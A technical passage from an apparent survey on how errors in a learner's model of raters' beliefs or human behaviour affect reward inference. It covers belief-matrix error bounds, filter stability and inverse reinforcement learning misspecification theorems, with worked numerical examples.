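The proof tracks $\Delta$ through the formula. Replacing $A$ with $\hat A$ changes $A^TA$ by at most $\rho(2\|A\| + \rho)$. A standard result on matrix inverses limits how far the inverse can then move, as long as the change stays below the point at which $\hat A^T\hat A$ might stop being invertible. Write $X = \|(A^TA)^{-1}\|$ and $Y = \|A\|$. That point is $1/X$, and Lang and colleagues keep the change to at most half of it by requiring

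$$\rho \le Y \quad\text{and}\quad \rho \le -Y + \sqrt{Y^2 + \tfrac{1}{2X}}.$$

The second limit is always the stricter one. Within it,

$$\|\tilde G - G\| \le \rho\,\|G\|\,Q(X,Y), \qquad Q(X,Y) = XY\,(12XY^2 + 1).$$

The 12 comes from rounding up several terms in the proof and has nothing to do with raters.

A bound on the return also gives a bound on regret. A policy's expected return is an average over trajectories, so if the learner misjudges every trajectory by at most $e$, it misjudges every policy by at most $e$. Let $\pi^*$ be the truly best policy, $\tilde\pi$ the policy that is best under $\tilde G$, and $J$ the expected return. Then

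$$J_G(\pi^*) \le J_{\tilde G}(\pi^*) + e \le J_{\tilde G}(\tilde\pi) + e \le J_G(\tilde\pi) + 2e.$$

The regret is therefore at most $2e$, where $e$ is the bound on $\|\tilde G - G\|$.

When $B$ is square and invertible, the learner can simply invert its matrix, and Lang and colleagues get a simpler result. For $\rho \le 1/(2\|B^{-1}\|)$, the error in any policy's expected return is at most

$$2\rho\,\|B\|\,\|G\|\,\|B^{-1}\|^2.$$

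### What makes the constant large

If two trajectories leave the rater with nearly the same beliefs, raising the return of one and lowering the return of the other barely changes the rater's reports. To infer returns from the reports, the learner has to amplify these small differences, which also amplifies errors in its assumed model of the rater's beliefs. The constant in the error bound therefore grows as trajectories become harder to tell apart using the rater's reports.

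The smallest singular value of $A$, written $s$ here, measures this. It is the factor by which $A$ shrinks the change in returns that it shrinks most. Since $X = 1/s^2$, the constant is

$$Q = \frac{12Y^3}{s^4} + \frac{Y}{s^2}.$$

When $s$ is small, halving it makes $Q$ about 16 times as large and cuts the largest permitted $\rho$ to about a quarter. Even at the largest possible $s$, the bound at the largest permitted $\rho$ is about 2.9 times $\|G\|$. The theorem is therefore informative only when $\rho$ is well below the largest permitted value.

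Much of this pessimism comes from the method of proof. A shorter argument, which is not in the paper, gives a tighter bound. Because $BG = \hat BG - \Delta G$, and the learner would recover $G$ perfectly from $\hat BG$, the whole error is whatever the learner infers from the stray term $\Delta G$. If $\hat s$ is the smallest singular value of the learner's own matrix $\hat A$, the inference magnifies that term by at most $1/\hat s$. Since $\hat s$ is at least $s - \rho$,

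$$\|\tilde G - G\| \le \frac{\rho}{\hat s}\,\|G\| \le \frac{\rho}{s-\rho}\,\|G\| \qquad (\rho < s).$$

The fourth power of $s$ no longer appears, and the bound depends on the size of the belief error relative to $s$. The middle expression is also useful in practice, because a developer can compute $\hat s$ without knowing the rater's true beliefs. The developer still needs $\rho$, which can come only from evidence about real raters.

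Both bounds also contain $\|G\|$, which grows with the number of trajectories. Twenty steps with two possible outcomes each give about a million trajectories. If each trajectory has a return of 1 or −1, $\|G\|$ is about 1,000, so the bound on the error for any single trajectory is about 1,000 times $\rho/\hat s$. Lang and Forré use features in place of trajectories. A rater's report is then the sum, over all features, of each feature's believed strength times its reward. This is also linear, so the shorter argument still works, with perhaps a few dozen feature rewards in place of a million returns.

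### A mild error

Three small cases show what the bounds allow and where they stop applying. The cases and their arithmetic are not from Lang and colleagues, except for a matrix in the first case, which comes from their appendix.

Two outcomes have returns $G = (1, 0)$, and each leaves its own log. Raters find the logs hard to read and give only a 2/3 probability to the outcome that actually produced the log. The learner thinks they read slightly better than that:

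$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raters value the two logs at 2/3 and 1/3. The learner solves $0.7x + 0.3y = 2/3$ and $0.3x + 0.7y = 1/3$ and infers about (0.917, 0.083), a Euclidean error of 0.12. The learner slightly underestimates the difference between the outcomes but ranks them correctly, so there is no regret if these are the only options.

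The difference between the matrices has size $\rho \approx 0.067$. Since $\|B\| = 1$ and $\|B^{-1}\| = 3$, the square-matrix bound applies up to $\rho = 1/6$. It bounds the error by $2 \times 0.067 \times 9 = 1.2$, ten times the actual error. The corresponding bound on regret is 2.4, although regret can't exceed 1. The general theorem doesn't apply, because it requires $\rho$ to be below about 0.027.

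Suppose a developer wants the error in the return to be at most 10% of $\|G\|$. The table gives the largest mistake in each probability at which each method still guarantees this.

| Method | Largest mistake in each probability |
|---|---|
| General theorem | 0.00005 |
| Square-matrix bound | 0.003 |
| Shorter argument, $\rho/(s-\rho)$ | 0.015 |
| Exact calculation for this case | 0.02 |

The general theorem shows that the inferred return doesn't jump when the matrix changes slightly. But it gives a poor estimate of how accurate a belief model has to be, because it requires beliefs about 400 times as accurate as this case needs.

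### A reversal

Now suppose raters can barely read the logs and give the right outcome a probability of 0.52. The learner assumes 0.48, so its matrix is the true one with the rows swapped:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.52 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.52 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.48 & 0.52 \\ 0.52 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raters value the logs at 0.52 and 0.48. The learner infers returns of (0, 1), which fit those values exactly, and trains the agent to produce the worse outcome. The naive learner treats the raters' values as the returns, ranks the outcomes correctly and has zero regret.

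No entry is off by more than 0.04, but $s$ is also only 0.04, and $\rho$ is 0.08. The square-matrix bound would require $\rho$ to be at most 0.02, and the general theorem would require about 0.0004. Neither applies. The next table keeps the same raters and varies the probability the learner assumes they give to the right outcome:

| Assumed probability | Inferred returns |
|---|---|
| 1 (the naive learner) | (0.52, 0.48) |
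| 0.75 | (0.54, 0.46) |
| 0.54 | (0.75, 0.25) |
| 0.52 (correct) | (1, 0) |
| 0.51 | (1.5, −0.5) |
| 0.501 | (10.5, −9.5) |
| 0.499 | (−9.5, 10.5) |
| 0.48 | (0, 1) |

In this case the naive learner is a belief-aware learner that assumes raters read the logs perfectly. Overestimating how well raters read therefore gives a result between the naive answer and the true one, and the ranking stays correct. Underestimating how well they read exaggerates the difference between the outcomes, and a large enough underestimate reverses their order. A developer who is unsure how well raters read would do better here to correct too little than too much.

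These raters' choices reveal little, so learning from them would take many comparisons. With $\beta = 1$, they prefer the first log about 51% of the time, and distinguishing that from 50% by two standard errors takes about 10,000 comparisons. Inverting the correct matrix then multiplies any sampling error left in the difference between the two log values by 25. The robustness theorem doesn't cover this problem because it assumes that the learner knows the observation return exactly.

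Correction can also do worse than no correction even when the matrix is exactly right. In Lang and colleagues' example, two options worth 0 look alike, raters think them equally likely, and a third option is worth 1. Inferred returns of (2, −2, 1) then fit the feedback perfectly. This error comes from ambiguity, so better estimates of the raters' beliefs wouldn't help, whereas they would remove the whole error in the reversal.

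### An ambiguity that the learner cannot see

The theorem's requirement of no ambiguity is essential. Take three outcomes with returns $(0, 1, -10)$, the last of them a disaster. Two different logs both leave the rater thinking "first or second, equally likely", and a third log reveals the disaster. The learner has every entry right except in the first row, where it moves a small probability $\varepsilon$ from the second outcome to the disaster:

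$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat B = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 - \varepsilon & \varepsilon \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raters value the three logs at 0.5, 0.5 and −10. Under the true matrix, these values show only that the first two returns add up to 1. Under the learner's matrix, the first two logs differ, because the first carries a slight risk of disaster. Since raters value both logs equally, the learner has to explain why moving probability from the second outcome to the disaster makes no difference. The only explanation is that the second outcome is as bad as the disaster:

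$$\varepsilon\,(z - y) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; y = z = -10, \qquad x = 1 - y = 11.$$

The learner infers $(11, -10, -10)$ for every $\varepsilon$ above zero, even one in a billion. It then trains the agent to produce the first outcome and loses 1. If there were also a safe fourth outcome, worth 5 and with an unmistakable log, the learner would still choose the first outcome and lose 5. If the disaster were worth −1,000, the learner would infer 1,001 for the first outcome, so the possible loss depends on the disaster's return and not on $\varepsilon$.

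The direction of the error matters, but its size does not. If the learner had taken $\varepsilon$ from the first outcome instead, it would have inferred $(-10, 11, -10)$ and chosen the best of the three. The feedback leaves this choice open, so an arbitrary error in the matrix determines it.

A learner that checked its own matrix for ambiguity would find none, because $\hat B$ is invertible. But $\hat s$ is only about $\varepsilon/2$, while the error in the matrix has size $\rho = \sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, so $\rho/\hat s$ stays near 2.8 however small $\varepsilon$ becomes. If $\hat s$ is no larger than the plausible error in the matrix, the developer can't rule out that the true matrix is ambiguous.

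Learners often add a penalty for large rewards, which limits the damage. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a penalty of 0.001 times the sum of squared returns, the inferred returns are about $(0.8, 0.3, -10)$. The learner would now take the safe option worth 5. It still ranks the first outcome above the second, because the penalty shrinks the false difference between them without removing it.

### How errors build up in beliefs computed over time

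Lang and colleagues take the belief matrix as given and don't specify how the learner obtains it. One option is to learn a model of the environment and use Bayes' rule to compute from it what a well-informed observer would believe. Zolnouri and Cayci (June 2026) trace how errors in such a model affect the learned reward.

In this setting, a hidden state changes at every step and produces a noisy observation. The learner keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it in two stages by Bayesian filtering. It first uses its model of how states change to predict the next state. Then it corrects the prediction by giving more weight to states that make the new observation likely. A wrong model adds error at both stages, and the next update starts from a belief that is already wrong.

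A new observation can move a mistaken belief further from the truth. McDonald and Yüksel (2019), in *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient*, give an example with three states. One observer starts with the correct probabilities (0.05, 0.65, 0.30) and another with (0.20, 0.65, 0.15). Their beliefs differ by a total of 0.30 across the states. Both see the same measurement and interpret it correctly, yet the average difference rises to 0.3728. The largest increase comes from a measurement that rules out the third state. The observers then assign probabilities of 0.19 and 0.48 to the first state, and the total difference is 0.585.

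Randomness in the environment, by contrast, reduces errors in beliefs. If the next state depends only weakly on the current one, two observers who disagree about the present will mostly agree about what comes next. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (2013) used this effect to show that errors from approximate beliefs tend to fade quickly as a process evolves, so they don't accumulate.

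The Dobrushin coefficient measures the effect. For two starting states, list the probabilities of each next state side by side and add up the smaller number in each pair. McDonald and Yüksel use the rows (0, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/2, 1/2, 0), which overlap by 1/3. The coefficient is the smallest overlap between any two starting states. Call it $\kappa_P$ for changes of state, and let $\kappa_\Phi$ be the corresponding overlap between the observations that different states produce. The prediction stage shrinks a disagreement to at most $1 - \kappa_P$ times its size. The correction stage can enlarge it on average by a factor of up to $2 - \kappa_\Phi$. McDonald and Yüksel conclude that the effect of a wrong starting belief dies away exponentially if

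$$(1-\kappa_P)(2-\kappa_\Phi) < 1.$$

A wrong model causes errors at every step and not just at the start, so Zolnouri and Cayci need a stronger condition:

$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1.$$

If $e_t$ is the expected belief error at step $t$ and $c$ is the new error that the wrong model adds per step, then $e_{t+1} \le \alpha e_t + c$. Both observers start from the same belief, so adding up the series gives

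$$e_t \le \frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}\,c < \frac{c}{1-\alpha}.$$

The expected belief error levels off however long the run lasts. The per-step error $c$ is proportional to the errors in the model's parameters. In a four-state example from the paper, $\kappa_P = 0.71$ and $\kappa_\Phi = 0.32$, so $\alpha = 0.88$, and the expected belief error never exceeds about eight times $c$.

The condition suits environments whose state keeps changing at random, but many tasks for software agents are not like that. An installed package stays installed, and a missing one doesn't appear by itself. A state with the package and a state without it therefore have no next state in common, so $\kappa_P = 0$ and $\alpha$ is at least 1 whatever the observations. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too conservative for nearly deterministic environments.

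The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so errors need not accumulate when it fails. It is also harder to meet when observations are informative. When observations from some pair of states never overlap, $\kappa_\Phi = 0$, and the condition requires $\kappa_P$ to exceed 3/4. But observations that identify the state can correct a wrong belief, which McDonald and Yüksel describe as a second route to stability, separate from the mixing of states. In the installation example, a verbose log that proves success would correct earlier mistakes about whether the package is there.

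### From wrong beliefs to a wrong reward

The reward in Zolnouri and Cayci's model is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions, with unknown weights. Since the learner doesn't see the states, it averages the features under its beliefs about them, sums these averages along each trajectory, and fits the weights to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry rule. Errors in its beliefs therefore become errors in the features, as in a regression with badly measured inputs.

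Their bound on the error in the weights has three parts. Leaving out logarithms and constants that depend on the problem,

$$\text{error} \;\lesssim\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\frac{T\,\epsilon}{k\sqrt{\zeta}}}_{\text{wrong beliefs}} + \underbrace{r\sqrt{\zeta}}_{\text{regularisation}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights, $N$ the number of comparisons, $T$ the length of a trajectory and $\epsilon$ the average belief error per step. The weight vector has length at most $r$. The regularisation term comes from $\zeta$, which keeps the analysis valid when the comparisons barely test some combinations of features. The number $k$ reflects how much can be learned from a single choice about the size of a difference in return.

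More comparisons shrink only the first part. Zolnouri and Cayci set $\zeta$ roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$, which makes the other two parts proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$. Halving the bound on the error that remains after unlimited comparisons therefore takes beliefs about four times as accurate. In Lang and colleagues' theorem, halving the belief error is enough, but that theorem excludes ambiguity. Zolnouri and Cayci allow for feature combinations that the data hardly test, but their error measure gives those combinations less weight, so the bound offers little protection if the trained policy exploits one of them.

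$k$ falls very quickly as the range of possible returns widens, because a rater who almost always picks the better of two trajectories reveals which is better but not by how much. If each step can raise or lower the return by at most 0.1, $k$ is about 0.1 for 10 steps and about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ for 100 steps. The bound for the 100-step task is then useless at any realistic number of comparisons.

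The bound is loose for short tasks too. In the paper's simulations, the most accurate beliefs have an average error of 0.05, and at that error the two parts of the bound that don't shrink with more data add up to about 8. The limit on the weights alone guarantees an error of at most 4.4 on the same scale, without any comparisons. Even with unlimited data, the bound improves on that guarantee only if the belief error is around 0.01 or less.

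Zolnouri and Cayci also convert the error in the weights into an error in the estimated value of a fixed policy, which divides the whole bound by $\sqrt\zeta$. The regularisation part alone then equals the largest error that the limit on the weights permits, so the bound adds no information beyond that limit. It also applies to the policy that generated the data and does not bound the regret of a policy trained on the learned reward.

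### What the simulations add

Zolnouri and Cayci tested each stage separately in simulations, using artificial problems and no human raters. For the first stage, filtering, they generated environments with 20 hidden states, perturbed the models by known amounts, and ran the true and perturbed filters on the same 25-step histories. The gap between the two filters' beliefs rose at first and then levelled off. It was larger in environments with larger $\alpha$ and grew roughly in proportion to the perturbation. These results match the theorem, although the environments came from the range in which the theorem applies.

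For the second stage, they estimated the environment model from runs with hidden states. They used a variant of expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden states and refitting the model, and started it close to the truth in five environments chosen to satisfy the theory's conditions. With 80,000 runs of 200 steps each, plus 25,000 more to tune the method, the typical error fell to about 42% of its starting value after 20 rounds and was levelling off. A version with nearly exact gradients reached 29%. A learned model can therefore keep a substantial error even with plentiful data and favourable conditions.

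The last simulation is the closest to reward learning from raters. It skips filtering and adds belief errors of a chosen size, with averages from 0.05 to 0.30. Simulated raters judged pairs of 10-step trajectories using the correct beliefs, and the learner fitted five reward weights using the distorted ones. The number of comparisons ranged from 10 to 50,000, with 100 trials at each setting. The error in the weights fell with more comparisons, and for a given number of comparisons it was generally larger when the beliefs were less accurate. The measured errors always stayed below the theoretical bound, but this is weak support for the bound because it exceeds the largest possible error.

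### When the result applies to a rater's beliefs

The beliefs in Zolnouri and Cayci's analysis are the learner's own estimates of the hidden state, while the raters' preferences follow the exact beliefs that Bayes' rule would give someone who saw the same history and knew the true environment. Belief-aware learning is meant to solve nearly the reverse problem, in which the rater may have the wrong model.

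The whole result carries over if raters are such ideal observers and the learner approximates their beliefs with an inexact model of the environment. For other raters, only the second half can carry over. Zolnouri and Cayci point out that the learner's beliefs need not come from a filter, because the reward analysis requires only that they be close to the correct ones. The same reasoning should work with a rater's actual beliefs, however mistaken, in place of the correct ones. The rater would still have to choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, and the reward would still have to be a weighted sum of known features. The learner would also need a guarantee that its estimates of the rater's beliefs are accurate on average over each trajectory.

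The first half of the analysis can't provide that guarantee, because the mixing condition only limits how far the learner's beliefs are from those of a perfect Bayesian observer. It doesn't limit how far that observer's beliefs are from those of a rater who doesn't know that the installer prints nothing when it succeeds. With such a rater, improving the model of the environment could even move the learner's estimates further from what the rater believes.

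A filter also differs from a rater in that its belief about each step uses only the evidence up to that step, while a rater who reads a finished log can revise earlier judgements. If an error message near the end shows that an installation failed ten lines earlier, the rater will probably count the earlier step as a failure, but the filter's belief that the step succeeded will stay high. The belief matrix $B$ handles this correctly because each row gives probabilities for whole trajectories given the complete observation. To apply Zolnouri and Cayci's reward bound to such a rater, the learner would need beliefs that account for later evidence at every step.

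## Worst-case results on wrong human models in inverse reinforcement learning

To infer a person's reward from their actions, inverse reinforcement learning has to assume a behavioural model. One of the most common applies the Boltzmann rule to actions:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)},$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards.

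That return depends on where the actions lead. Someone who wrongly thinks an installer fails half the time will act on a wrong $Q^*$, and a learner that assumes this person knows the true failure rate has the wrong behavioural model. Raters' beliefs are about what has already happened, but the calculation is the same. A person who gives an installation a 50% chance of success values the attempt the same way a rater values a silent log that they trust with probability 0.5.

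The main theorems on inverse reinforcement learning show that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed beliefs can make the inferred reward useless, whereas under the bound for belief matrices, small errors in beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. Both results are correct, and comparing them shows when a slightly wrong belief model is safe.

### When a wrong model does no harm

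Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. The person follows the model $g$, but the learner assumes $f$. If the person's reward is $R^*$, the learner observes the policy $g(R^*)$ and, with unlimited data, infers a reward $R_h$ that satisfies $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$.

The inferred reward need not equal the true one. For some purposes it is enough that both have the same optimal policies. A stricter standard is that they put all policies in the same order, from best to worst. Once a standard for equivalence is fixed, $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

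1. If $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$, then $R_h$ and $R^*$ are equivalent.
2. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent, so the learner would succeed if its model were right.
3. The person never follows a policy that $f$ cannot produce.
4. $f$ and $g$ differ.

The second condition rules out cases in which the learner succeeds only because the person's quirks happen to avoid the model's blind spots.

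Given that condition, Skalse and Abate prove that $f$ is robust to $g$ exactly when $g(R) = f(t(R))$, where $t$ replaces each reward with an equivalent one. This means the person must behave as the learner's model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward. If they do, then $f(R_h) = f(t(R^*))$, so $R_h$ is equivalent to $t(R^*)$ and therefore to $R^*$. For the converse, let $t(R)$ be a reward that the learner could infer from $g(R)$. Then $t(R)$ is equivalent to $R$ because $f$ is robust to $g$.

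This lists every mistake that each standard model tolerates. The maximum causal entropy model in the table assumes that people maximise their return plus a bonus for keeping their choices random.

| Assumed model | Mistakes that keep the optimal policies | Mistakes that keep the whole ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Any rule under which the best actions are the most likely and every action has some chance | A wrong $\beta$ only |
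| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus only |
| Optimal behaviour | None | None |

The Boltzmann model is the most robust to misspecification. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 1 and 0, and a person takes the best one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model still finds the optimal policy because it correctly identifies the best action, but it wrongly concludes that the other two are equally good. A wrong $\beta$ is harmless because it only rescales the reward, as it does with raters' comparisons.

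False beliefs about the environment fail even the looser standard, because for some rewards they change which action looks best.

### A wrong belief about where actions lead

Suppose a person can attempt an installation or skip it, and skipping is worth 0. An attempt brings a reward of $x$ if it succeeds and $y$ if it fails. The person thinks it succeeds half the time and acts as if attempting were worth 1. In fact it succeeds 60% of the time. Their behaviour shows only that $0.5x + 0.5y = 1$, which many rewards satisfy:

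| Reward for success, $x$ | Reward for failure, $y$ | Value at the believed rate of 50% | Value at the actual rate of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −8 | 10 | 1 | −0.8 |

A person with any of these rewards behaves the same way. But an agent that knows the actual rate should attempt the installation under the first two rewards and skip it under the last.

Skalse and Abate call a change from one row to another S′-redistribution, where $S'$ stands for the next state. It moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward:

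$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R_2(s,a,s') - R_1(s,a,s')\big] = 0.$$

Here $\tau$ is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state. The definition depends on $\tau$, so a redistribution that balances at one success rate does not balance at another. If the person believes in a success rate of $p$ and the actual rate is $q$, then

$$\underbrace{qx + (1-q)y}_{\text{actual value}} = \underbrace{px + (1-p)y}_{\text{value shown by behaviour}} + (q-p)(x-y).$$

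The behaviour reveals nothing about $x - y$, so the last term can take any value unless $q = p$.

Skalse and Abate use this to prove that no standard model is robust to a wrong transition function. If the learner and the person assume different transitions, at least one of them must be wrong about the real ones. When the person is wrong, two people with different best policies in the real environment can behave identically, so the learner can't be right about both. When the learner is wrong, its model treats some rewards as interchangeable even though they favour different policies in the real environment, which violates the second condition.

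The argument requires almost no assumptions about how people choose. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper that unifies their earlier ones, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that it applies to any policy computed from $Q^*$. A more realistic model of people's random errors therefore wouldn't help if it still derived their choices from the expected returns of actions.

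The inferred reward can even be the exact opposite of the true one. In another of their examples, an agent moves on a grid whose edges wrap around. The person thinks the floor is slippery, so a step right is equally likely to land directly right, up and right, or down and right, and other steps slip in the same way. Two different rewards can fit the person's behaviour. In one way of filling in the numbers, the first reward gives 3 for moving directly right and −3 for moving directly left. The second gives −3 for directly right, 3 for directly left, 3 for each right diagonal and −3 for each left diagonal. On a slippery floor, both rewards make a step right worth 1 on average, a step left worth −1, and a step up or down worth 0. If the floor isn't slippery, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

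### A wrong discount factor

Many models discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. A learner that assumes the wrong $\gamma$ has a similar problem, this time because reward can move between earlier and later steps. Potential shaping is the change, described earlier, that attaches an arbitrary number to each state. When the reward can depend on the next state, and $\Phi(s)$ is the number, the new reward is

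$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ on entering a state $s'$ and loses $\Phi(s')$ one step later. The loss cancels the gain only when the agent's discount factor is $\gamma$.

Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination for a reward of 1, or take a detour that gives 2 on the first step and 0 on the second. Setting $\Phi = 100$ at the halfway point of the detour, with $\gamma = 0.9$, changes the detour's rewards to $2 + 90 = 92$ and then −100. A person who discounts by 0.9 still values the detour at $92 - 90 = 2$, so their behaviour doesn't change. An agent that discounts by 0.95 values it at $92 - 95 = -3$ and goes straight. If the discount factors are closer together, a larger $\Phi$ is needed. The only exception is an environment where actions never affect the next state, because there is nothing to plan for.

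Letting the reward depend only on the state and the action doesn't prevent redistribution. Skalse and Abate point out that redistribution and shaping can still combine into a change that depends only on the state and the action, with the expected value of $\Phi(S')$ in place of $\Phi(s')$. That expectation depends on $\tau$, so a wrong transition function leaves a remainder that grows with $\Phi$.

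Stronger restrictions on the reward can make some errors in the human model harmless. For example, if the reward is known to be nonzero for only one transition, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so a mistake in it does no harm. But relying on such a restriction requires knowing that the person's actual reward meets it.

### How far off the reward can be

These theorems require exactly the right optimal policies, which is a demanding standard. In 2023 Skalse and Abate expected that if the assumed discount factor or transitions were nearly right, the inferred reward would rank policies roughly correctly. To test this, they needed a measure of the distance between two rewards.

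Ordinary Euclidean distance doesn't work. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it a long way without changing any decision, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but recommend opposite policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a measure called STARC instead. It works as follows:

1. Among all the rewards that differ from the given one only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, find the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
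2. Divide it by its length.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the Euclidean distance between the results.

The distance is 0 when two rewards order policies identically and 1 when they order them oppositely. A reward that values all policies equally is 0.5 away from any reward that doesn't. If a developer optimises one reward when the other is true, the regret, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. The largest possible regret is at least another constant times the distance, so a large distance always means that some change of policy would look like an improvement but do real harm.

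A model now counts as $\varepsilon$-robust if the inferred reward is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. The exact condition, in the same form as before, is that the person behaves as the model predicts for someone whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of theirs. Apart from changes that preserve the ordering, this allows a change of about $2\varepsilon$ times the length of the reward found in the first step, or about 10% of that length when $\varepsilon = 0.05$. (The conference paper gave $\varepsilon$, which the longer version corrects to $2\varepsilon$.)

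Their 2023 expectation was wrong in the worst case. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed transitions or discount factor differ at all from the person's, no standard model is $\varepsilon$-robust for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5. The proof uses a reward that has no effect on behaviour under one set of beliefs but affects which policies are best in the real environment. That reward and its negative produce the same behaviour, although they are at distance 1. Any reward the learner infers is at least 0.5 from one of them. In the worst case, a learner with almost perfect knowledge of the person's beliefs therefore does no better than one that assumes the person is indifferent between all policies.

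They also consider small errors in the predicted policy, whatever the cause. Under any behavioural model that varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small error can reverse the inferred ordering. With $\beta = 1$, a person who prefers one action to another by 0.02 chooses it 50.5% of the time. If the learner's prediction is off by one percentage point, it can infer the opposite preference. The same reversal can happen when raters can barely read the logs.

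Skalse and Abate show that setting a minimum length for the reward does not solve this problem. The reward of someone who is nearly indifferent can still meet the minimum, because potential shaping can make a reward arbitrarily long without affecting any decision.

They conclude that it may be prohibitively difficult to guarantee accurate inferences about people's preferences from their behaviour. A model fails their definition of robustness if even one pair of rewards violates it, and they acknowledge that the learner might still do well for most rewards. For example, if the true reward is probably simple and the learner prefers simple rewards, the model only needs to be robust among simple rewards.

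### A small bias that misleads the learner

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also begin with an impossibility result but reach a more optimistic conclusion. In their setup, the reward has parameters $\theta$, and the learner chooses the parameters that make the person's actions most likely under its model of the person. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability of the person's action to its probability under the model. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

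The negative result concerns continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. Given any finite set of observed actions and any human model, the learner infers some parameters. For true parameters far from the inferred ones, it is possible to construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts. The only difference is that a person with these true parameters is especially likely to choose actions in tiny intervals around the observed ones. The total width of these intervals can be arbitrarily small, so the KL divergence between the model and the person's behavior is negligible. Yet the observed actions are the most likely ones for this person, and the learner infers the wrong parameters from them.

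In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1. People with $\theta$ near 0 prefer low numbers, and people with $\theta$ near 1 prefer high ones. The learner sees a single action, 1, and infers that $\theta$ is about 1. In fact $\theta$ is about 0, but for people with this $\theta$, the probability density of actions in a tiny interval around 1 is a billion times what the model predicts.

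The theorem gives an error of more than half the largest possible squared distance, but the construction guarantees only a quarter. If $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the squared error can't exceed 0.25. A quarter of the maximum is still a large error from a negligible bias.

Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the bias has to fit the particular actions that the learner happened to observe. New observations would probably fall outside the intervals. This argument doesn't apply to false beliefs about the environment, which affect behaviour in the same way in every dataset.

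### When the error stays in proportion

For their positive result, Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one set of reward parameters $\theta$ and that the policies are strongly log-concave in $\theta$. Strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward in $\theta$ by at least some amount $c > 0$ everywhere, so the learner's fit has a single peak that isn't too flat. They show that the expected squared error in the parameters is then at most $2D/c$, where $D$ is the KL divergence at the true parameters, averaged over the states the person visits.

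With unlimited data, the bound has a short proof. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner's model gives to the person's actions. The learner picks the $\tilde\theta$ that minimises $L$, and

$$\frac{c}{2}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; L(\theta^*) - L(\tilde\theta) \;\le\; D.$$

The first step holds because $L$ curves upward by at least $c$ from its minimum. The second holds because $L(\theta^*)$ exceeds the entropy of the person's behaviour by exactly $D$, and no model can bring $L$ below that entropy. This version requires only the learner's own model to be log-concave, which a developer can check without knowing how people really behave.

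Hong and colleagues then apply the bound to people with false beliefs about the environment. If the believed and assumed transition probabilities for any action differ by at most $\Delta$, summed over next states, they derive

$$D \le \frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. The bound is very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and $\gamma = 0.98$, the factor in front of $\Delta$ is 75,000.

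It also suggests that the distance between the inferred and true parameters shrinks only with the square root of the error in beliefs. For small errors the truth is better than that. If the person's $Q$-values differ from the learner's by at most $d$, a standard inequality gives $D \le d^2/2$, so

$$\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\| \le \frac{d}{\sqrt c}.$$

The error is then proportional to the error in beliefs, as with belief matrices, but with $\sqrt c$ in place of the matrix's smallest singular value. Both measure how clearly the feedback distinguishes one reward from another.

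Skalse and Abate object that strong log-concavity is opaque, that Hong and colleagues don't establish when to expect it, and that real data rarely single out one reward. The first objection is partly justified for actions. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up is the best move if $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A person who often goes up could then have either a low $\theta$ or a high one, so the likelihood has two peaks.

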